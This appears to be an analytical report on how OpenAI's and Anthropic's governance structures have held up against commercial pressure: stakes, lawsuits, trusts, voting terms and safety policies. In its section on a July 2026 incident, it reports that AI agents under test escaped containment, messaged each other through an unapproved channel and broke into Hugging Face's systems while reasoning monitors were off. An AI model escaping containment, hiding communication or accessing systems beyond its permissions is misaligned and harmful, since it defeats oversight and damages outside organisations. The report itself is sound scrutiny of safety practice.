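The nonprofit gave up its claim to profits above the caps on investors' returns in exchange for a much larger ordinary stake. If investors had put in $10 billion under a cap of 100 times that amount, for example, they could have received up to $1 trillion, and the nonprofit would have received anything beyond that.

| Total value to share out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
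|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The ordinary stake is better for the nonprofit until the total reaches about $1.35 trillion. It is far worse if OpenAI becomes as valuable as its founders thought AGI might make it, which is the case the caps were meant for. These figures are invented and leave out employees' shares, the nonprofit's earlier 2% and its new right to more shares. OpenAI has never fully disclosed the caps, so outsiders cannot calculate the real crossover point.

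The foundation's stake might easily have been smaller. In January 2025 press reports put the nonprofit's proposed share at about $30 billion. The next month the board refused a $97.4 billion offer for the nonprofit's assets from a group led by Musk. The foundation eventually received a stake worth $130 billion. Some of the increase came from OpenAI's rising valuation, but the nonprofit's percentage rose too. Officials with the power to block the deal probably helped to raise the price, as at CareFirst.

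The foundation also receives more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this rewards the foundation for speed when the public might need caution. The foundation's ordinary stake has a similar effect, because successful releases make it richer. The safety committee is supposed to ignore the company's profits, but it belongs to the foundation, whose wealth depends on them.

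According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) credits the $167 billion figure to the New York Times. The foundation's 2025 grants equaled about 0.02% of those holdings, though by the end of the year it had owned its new stake for only two months. In March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

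### Musk's lawsuit

Musk helped fund OpenAI in its early years and left its board in 2018. He sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, when he already owned a competitor, xAI. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, donors cannot sue a nonprofit's directors for neglecting its purpose. Musk argued instead that OpenAI held his donations in a charitable trust to develop AI for the public, and that its leaders broke the trust by building a business with Microsoft.

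In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) put the claim at $150 billion. The verdict left the main questions open, including whether the donations had created a trust and, if so, whether the for-profit subsidiary or the later restructuring broke it. Any appeal would have to address whether Musk sued in time before it could reach those questions.

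Time limits on lawsuits make mission drift harder to challenge because drift is gradual. OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, more than five years before Musk filed his federal suit. A donor who waits until the drift is obvious may find that the time limit began with an early step that looked harmless and has already expired. California's attorney general has longer, with ten years to bring a charitable trust claim.

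The trial also produced evidence about the financial interests of OpenAI's insiders. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year after the restructuring, uses it to report that Altman owned stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. These facts do not prove that OpenAI overpaid or that personal gain drove the restructuring. But the non-distribution constraint does little to limit such interests, because the money reaches insiders through other companies.

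### Delayed and abandoned releases

Kolter testified at the trial that his committee had twice formally asked to delay a release. Other releases were delayed because the committee wanted more information first. He said nobody in the company had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), which audited OpenAI's compliance with the 20 commitments. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were involved or how long the delays lasted, so it is unknown how much they hurt the company.

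In August 2026 OpenAI decided that its new Astra models might be capable of very dangerous cyberattacks, and paused some of their training and testing while it tightened security. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. OpenAI paused again from September 20 to October 1 after a research model gained limited internet access, as it reported that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, Reuters reported on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

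These decisions are the best evidence that OpenAI still gives up something for safety, since delays hurt a company in a close race. But they are weaker evidence that the nonprofit's control works. Management seems to have made the August and September decisions, and nothing public shows what part the committee played. By then OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons for caution, because a serious security failure in July had brought it to the attention of California's attorney general.

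The lack of pushback also fits a milder form of the superstakeholder argument. Employees and investors may accept a delay of a few weeks, but they revolted when the board threatened the value of the whole company. The committee has not yet faced a decision that would cost employees and investors nearly as much.

### The July 2026 security incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only after Hugging Face made the attack public.

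OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. *Not For Private Gain* reports that agents had been exchanging messages through an unapproved channel since May. On June 27, staff connected suspicious activity with the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". The tests resumed on July 7, three days after the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI later acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

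On November 16, 2026, California sued the foundation and the PBC under its laws on unfair business practices and public nuisances. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In Boone's (2026) *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had found, and that OpenAI had investigated openly and strengthened its safeguards.

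The incident is clear evidence of poor safety practice, but a lab with no investors could have made the same mistakes. It would be evidence of mission drift if staff had kept the tests running to meet a commercial deadline. California's complaint suggests that they did, but no court has ruled on it. Anthropic and Meta also found that their models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious of these, but the others suggest that something besides OpenAI's structure contributed, possibly a race among all the companies or the novelty of the technology.

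The job of the nonprofit's safety committee includes overseeing the company's security practices, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May and June.

### Weaker written commitments

OpenAI's main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with new rules in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain compared the two documents.

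| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models that reach the most dangerous level | Further development stops | No such promise |
| Tests by outside experts | OpenAI works with them | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Mostly not covered |

California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own published framework. A company therefore has a reason to promise less in the document the state enforces and to keep its more ambitious promises elsewhere. OpenAI's older framework remains in force, but the company can depart from it at less legal risk.

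Critics say OpenAI has not kept even to the legally enforceable version. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including one on the danger of losing control of a model. In February, OpenAI disputed a similar accusation about an earlier model.

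The Preparedness Framework was also out of date. It called for a review at least once a year, but 17 months after its last revision it still did not mention the new corporate structure or specify safeguards for models at the highest risk level, which Astra had reached in cyber operations. In August OpenAI said it would update the framework.

*OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI removed explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring and dissolved four safety teams in roughly two years. These are weaker signs of drift, because a company can close a team and move its people and work elsewhere, and the wording of a mission statement is poor evidence of how a company tests its models.

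### A committee without known staff

The attorneys general required the company to give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs. By September 2026 the foundation had hired people to make grants but had no chief executive and no known employees to oversee the company. The safety committee's members are part-time directors. When a lawyer at the Musk trial asked whether the foundation had staff for AI safety research, Bret Taylor replied that the PBC "ensures safety" and that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research, but his description omits the foundation's most important power, which is to oversee the company.

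Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the PBC's board. As foundation directors, they are supposed to check decisions they may have made for the company. They must attend yearly training on keeping the two duties apart. Hansmann and Thomsen linked such overlap to lower profits at Danish companies, though they did not study safety. Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors in place early that September had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run financial companies that are OpenAI customers.

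OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on the day California sued, announced that four research organizations would work inside the company to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. The rules provide for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. The assessments could give the committee an independent source of information, but the arrangement is a pilot.

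### Two deadlines and a share sale

OpenAI had until late October 2026 to appoint a second director who would sit only on the foundation's board. On September 9, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, and he also joined the safety committee. *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses the appointment as the bare minimum, made during an uproar over safety. But OpenAI could have satisfied the rule with someone less critical. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

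OpenAI's PBC has to publish a report on progress toward its mission at least once a year, which suggests that the first was due by about October 28, 2026. None had appeared by September, and there was no sign of one in early December, though OpenAI could have published it without attracting attention. If the report is late, OpenAI has missed one of the few commitments that outsiders can check. Many smaller benefit corporations ignore their reporting duty, but few of them are monitored by two attorneys general, as OpenAI is.

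The planned IPO will change the pressures on OpenAI. The company raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the foundation's stake fell to about 22%. Stan (2026) reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* that, within days of the company's confidential IPO filing in June, 42 state attorneys general were investigating its treatment of users, their data and children. In August the chief financial officer told staff that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

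Employees who can sell their shares on any trading day may care less about a single board decision than they did in 2023, when most of their wealth depended on one pending sale. But OpenAI would also gain the kind of dispersed shareholders described in Hart and Zingales's theory. A hostile bidder could not replace the board while the foundation appoints it. This protection depends on the foundation keeping that power after the company goes public, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain were still asking OpenAI to confirm that the foundation would keep it.

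## Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Because it was never a charity, it has no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect, and the founders had to write any protection for the mission into the company's shares and contracts. They created a separate trust with the power to elect directors. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, ahead of OpenAI. Shortly before the sale, it reduced the trust's power to elect directors and gave its seven founders a narrow majority of the shareholders' votes.

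### A trust with one share

Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its first charter, from 2021, stated the aim as "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", according to Willison (2026). Both wordings leave the directors almost free to decide what counts as meeting the aim.

In 2023 Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that they would have backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which now consists of a single share. The share earns nothing and the trustees cannot sell it, but it lets them elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number of these directors was to grow as time passed and Anthropic raised more money,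 until they formed a majority.

Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, and the trustees have since elected their successors to one-year terms. They hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) pointed out when former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined them. Having no equity avoids a problem at OpenAI, where the foundation that oversees safety grows richer when the company does well.

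The trustees choose directors and advise the board and management, but they do not run the company. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the trust as able to block important decisions. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) read the charter in force that October as giving the trust a less direct power. Anthropic had to notify the trust before steps such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and trustees who objected would presumably have had to stop the transfer through the directors they had elected.

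### Could investors remove it?

The original design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Anthropic called this provision a failsafe, because nobody had tried such a trust before.

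Anthropic did not disclose how large the majority had to be. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical essay, argued that a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might be able to reach it. Brian Israel, a lawyer at Anthropic, told Time magazine in 2024 that neither company had voting shares, so neither would count toward the majority. That answers the concern about those two investors, but it also means that owners of fewer shares could form the majority. If a company has 100 shares, 30 of them non-voting, and abolishing its trust takes 75% of the votes, the owners of 53 shares could do it.

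The agreement that governs the trust was secret until shortly before the share sale. The charter gave shareholders no way to override the trust, so loops inferred that this failsafe had to be in the trust agreement. A second secret document, a voting agreement, might also have limited whom the trustees could elect. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, with the trust agreement among its 33 exhibits. Investors therefore had less than a month to study the agreement before the sale.

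The new voting terms make a revolt by outside investors much less likely to succeed. The founders now hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. If those votes count toward a failsafe that allows changes to the trust with, say, 75% of the vote, outside investors could not change the trust on their own even if they all agreed. The founders could do so with the support of about half of the other votes. The summary of voting rights on the front page of the prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), does not mention a failsafe.

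### Control before and after the sale

| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Directors the trust elects on its own | Four | Three |
| Directors other shareholders elect | Two by holders of common shares, one by holders of preferred shares | Three, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes |
| The seventh director | One of the trust's four | The trust nominates, but a board committee can object |
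| Votes of Amazon, Google and other business partners | Mostly none | Mostly none |

Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the directors. The word "generally" matters because the trust cannot elect or remove one of its four directors without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, according to Ortutay. If the committee refuses, the question may go to a vote of the employees, according to a TechCrunch report cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). The trust can still remove this director for misconduct without anyone's consent.

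Suppose the managers want to release a model that the trustees think dangerous. Under the old terms, the trust could replace any of its four directors who favored the release, until a majority of the board opposed it. Under the new terms, the trust can count on at most three votes. If the seventh director favors the release, the trust needs the committee's consent to remove them, because favoring a release is hardly misconduct. If the committee refuses, the employees decide. Many of them own shares that the release might make more valuable, and OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than most, but nobody has tested this.

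The founders' votes come from a single share, Class F, which also earns nothing. A majority of the seven founders decides how to cast its votes, and if they cannot form a majority, the votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities under agreements the charities cannot revoke. His sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, chairs the board and sits on the nominating committee. Companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange normally need independent directors on that committee. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", as Reuters explained in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The exemption has helped her, a founder, gain a say over the trust's choice of director.

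Anthropic justifies the founders' votes by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The founders also needed the votes to keep control, since Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Without those votes, investors could have elected three directors to press for profit. The new terms therefore protect the mission well against shareholders, but they weaken the trust's protection against the founders.

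Stavros Gadinis, the Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that the trust has limited power to hold the company to its mission. It cannot make everyday decisions, and if it disagrees with the directors, it may be unable to remove a majority of them. He thought the public scrutiny of a listed company might do as much as the special shares to keep the company to its mission.

The trust's position should improve when the founders leave. Once most of them have gone, their special share disappears and directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year. A hostile buyer would need at least two elections to replace most of a board with staggered terms, and at Anthropic the trust would also still elect directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the founders to run Anthropic for an indefinite period and the trust to run it after they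 leave.

### Revenue, losses and promises to spend

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Revenue grew 47% from the previous quarter, compared with 144% growth in the second quarter. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because of expensive short-term computing contracts.

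The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares. When the shares rose in value, so did the notes, and Anthropic recorded the increase as a loss. Mowshowitz gives the same explanation for an earlier loss of about $80 billion, and says Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of the year was positive, at $3.9 billion. By his count, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), the share sale brought in about $117 billion more.

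With that much cash, Anthropic does not have to cut corners to survive the next year, but its future spending commitments put it under pressure. By November these totaled about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly over ten years, they would cost over $22 billion a quarter, compared with revenue of $17 billion. The actual payments will be less even, and Anthropic may be able to renegotiate or resell some of the computing. But it is counting on fast revenue growth to meet these commitments, and a long pause in releasing models would put that growth at risk while the payments were still due.

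### Suppliers that own shares

Several of the companies that Anthropic pays for computing also finance it. Broadcom, a chip company, agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of cash for equipment rent. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic pays $1 billion of rent this way, it will owe about $1.56 billion after five years. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic shares in the November sale.

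Google bought about $10 billion of shares at the same time, which cut the additional funding Anthropic could request from it from $20 billion to $10 billion. Google's funding agreement let it make up to $30 billion conditional on revenue targets, according to Rijo. Some of Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together hold $269 billion of Anthropic's computing contracts. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude through their cloud services, so each is a supplier, a sales channel and a shareholder.

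These partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have no votes but generally gain them when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon has also agreed to limit its stake to 12%. The partners are close to what *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls superstakeholders, because Anthropic would struggle to replace their computing power. Denying them votes does little to reduce that dependence. A revenue target, for example, makes delaying a release more expensive even if no one threatens the board. This does not show that Google or Amazon has ever opposed a safety measure, and no such dispute has become public.

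### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains its main promises about dangerous models. The first version sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous microbes, and required stronger precautions at each higher level.

| Version | When Anthropic would stop |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | It would pause training of more powerful models, and hold back releases, if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do |
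| October 2024 | Once a model crossed a danger threshold, it needed stronger safeguards or temporary ones that worked as well; without them, Anthropic would not train comparable or stronger models |
| February 2026 | It would delay development if its leaders thought that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant |

The 2023 promise to pause applied whatever Anthropic's rivals were doing. The 2026 version removed it, so Anthropic no longer has to pause if it thinks it is behind or level with its rivals. Jared Kaplan, a founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that pausing alone would help nobody if competitors kept going. In place of the promise, Anthropic committed to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for improving safety.

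Anthropic had made smaller retreats before. In May 2025, days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it decided that the security required for such models did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing them. It also applied its stricter safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed them.

Of all the changes at Anthropic, dropping the promise to pause looks most like mission drift under competition. The company had once used the promise to distinguish itself, and Kaplan, a founder, cited competitors as the reason for giving it up. His argument has some merit, since a careful developer that stops may lose its influence to a careless one. But rivals can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop. The change is also in what Anthropic promised rather than in what it did, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the old policy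 would have forced a pause that the new one avoided.

Anthropic did hold a model back after the change. In April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to selected organizations so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. This probably cost it sales, though Anthropic was also short of computing power and might have struggled to serve everyone.

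### The dispute with the Defense Department

In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, alongside one for Google. Anthropic accepted military work in general but ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline in late February and threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could drive away other military contractors.

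Amodei refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department applied the label. Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which illustrates Fried and Reiter's point that less restricted competitors can take the business a mission-bound company turns down. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits, but critics doubted the wording was as strict.

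Anthropic sued in March. Its chief financial officer told the court that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions to several billion dollars. On August 27 a federal court in California ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

The accounts show little sign of the feared losses. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and more than doubled in the quarter after the dispute. Some of the publicity may have helped, since the Claude app reached the top of Apple's American download chart the day after the deadline. But Amodei could not have known this when he refused, and the threat went well beyond the $200 million contract. The episode is the best evidence that Anthropic will risk a lot of money to keep a limit on how people use its models.

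Anthropic kept its limits on military use in the same week that it dropped its promise to pause. The limits were narrow, and breaking them would have been an obvious surrender to the government. A pause would have meant falling behind in its whole business for an unknown time, and no outsider was demanding it. In normal times the limits required less sacrifice than the promise to pause, though keeping them that week required considerable sacrifice.

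### Calls for a slower race

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development. That November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out possible legislation that would let the government block risky training, put outside evaluators inside the laboratories, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies they regulate.

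Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as accepting embedded evaluators without waiting for rivals, but leaving the other measures until the whole industry has to comply. If Anthropic alone waited 90 days, and this put off one quarter of growth at the latest rate, it would give up about $8 billion of revenue in that quarter, even if no customer left for good. If every developer had to wait, the revenue would still come later, but Anthropic would lose less ground to rivals. Supporting a law that binds every developer is therefore consistent with both a sincere fear of AI and an interest in not being undercut.

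Anthropic also says in the prospectus that it wants its models to take over more of the work of building their successors. By Mowshowitz's account, it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. Amodei's waiting period would slow that work down. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly in the prospectus and plays down how much it would pay for safety. A prospectus is meant to sell shares, so some reassurance is to be expected. But investors also learn from it what management expects to deliver, and they may later object if Anthropic chooses caution instead.

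Anthropic asked Congress for weaker rules in private than it called for in public. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026), safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a license, and the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

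In his November plan, Amodei asked for more than the leaked draft did, and he may have been responding to the criticism, which came first. Companies often draft bills they think can pass, and a weak law might still bind rivals that have no policy. But Anthropic's influence on legislation is part of its conduct, and the company privately proposed limits on the government that its chief executive did not mention when warning the public.

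Some of the criticism came from Anthropic's own staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning models with human intentions, stayed. He put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but thought current models posed little danger. The two seem to disagree more about whether working at Anthropic helps than about how dangerous AI may become. Coxon might have objected just as strongly to Anthropic's original plan, so the resignation alone does not show that the company has drifted from its mission.

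### The benefit fund and the benefit report

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would commit 5% of its shares to a new fund, if shareholders agreed. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected before the sale, those shares would be worth $75 billion. Under the plan in *Investing in the public benefit*, the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. The money could go to nonprofits or directly to groups of people, such as workers who have lost their jobs to AI, but not to lobbying or politicians.

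Anthropic set up the fund as a wholly owned company instead of a charity so that it could give in different ways. The fund therefore has no independent owner to protect its purpose. Blue Cross foundations, by contrast, kept the money from conversions even when the insurers' new owners had other plans for it. Anthropic's board has promised to give, but the company will control the assets until it gives them away. The extra shares for growth also give the fund an interest in a rising share price, which the OpenAI Foundation has too.

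The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 2% stake in the company would give Amodei $30 billion, of which he would keep $6 billion. The pledge weakens the argument that insiders' personal gain explains Anthropic's commercial choices, but does not rule it out, because $6 billion is still a fortune and control of the company is valuable in itself.

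Unlike many benefit corporations, Anthropic has published an account of its public benefit. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* measures progress toward five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and sharing AI's benefits widely, and the company plans to publish one every year. Anthropic chose the goals and assessed its own progress. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei listed among the successes more than 33,000 serious software flaws that security workers had found with Claude. In Anthropic's public list of such flaws, a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

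### What the trust has done

The founders and their managers made nearly all the decisions that show how Anthropic acts under pressure. Amodei refused the Defense Department's terms and called for a slower race. Kaplan defended dropping the promise to pause. As far as is known, the trust has only elected directors, including Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drugmaker Novartis. It probably also elected Chris Liddell, a former White House official, although Anthropic did not say so. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, so the trust's choices have some influence over safety even when the trustees are silent.

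The trust also had a say in at least one important retreat, the removal of the promise to pause. The scaling policy let the board make changes after consulting the trust, and no trustee seems to have objected publicly to this one. The trustees may have agreed with Kaplan, or they may have objected in private. They wrote a closing commentary for the company's benefit report, but commenting in the company's own report is a mild form of oversight.

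The trust's membership has moved away from AI safety. Paul Christiano, now an OpenAI director, was one of the first trustees and left in 2024. By late October 2026 the trustees were Neil Shah, the chair and a global health specialist; Bernanke; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The fifth seat was vacant. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good-governance body rather than an AI safety one. Experienced outsiders may be better at standing up to a chief executive than researchers who share his views, but they will find it harder to judge for themselves whether a model is dangerous.

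Jay Kreps, a director elected by the trust, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had still not replaced him by late October. His departure left the board with three trust-elected directors out of six, instead of four out of seven, and the charter let the chief executive break ties. The trust therefore lacked a majority while Anthropic was preparing the new voting terms. Delaware law usually gives the holders of a class of shares a separate vote on charter changes that weaken their rights, so the trustees probably had to approve the loss of their free choice of a fourth director, though they have not explained any such decision.
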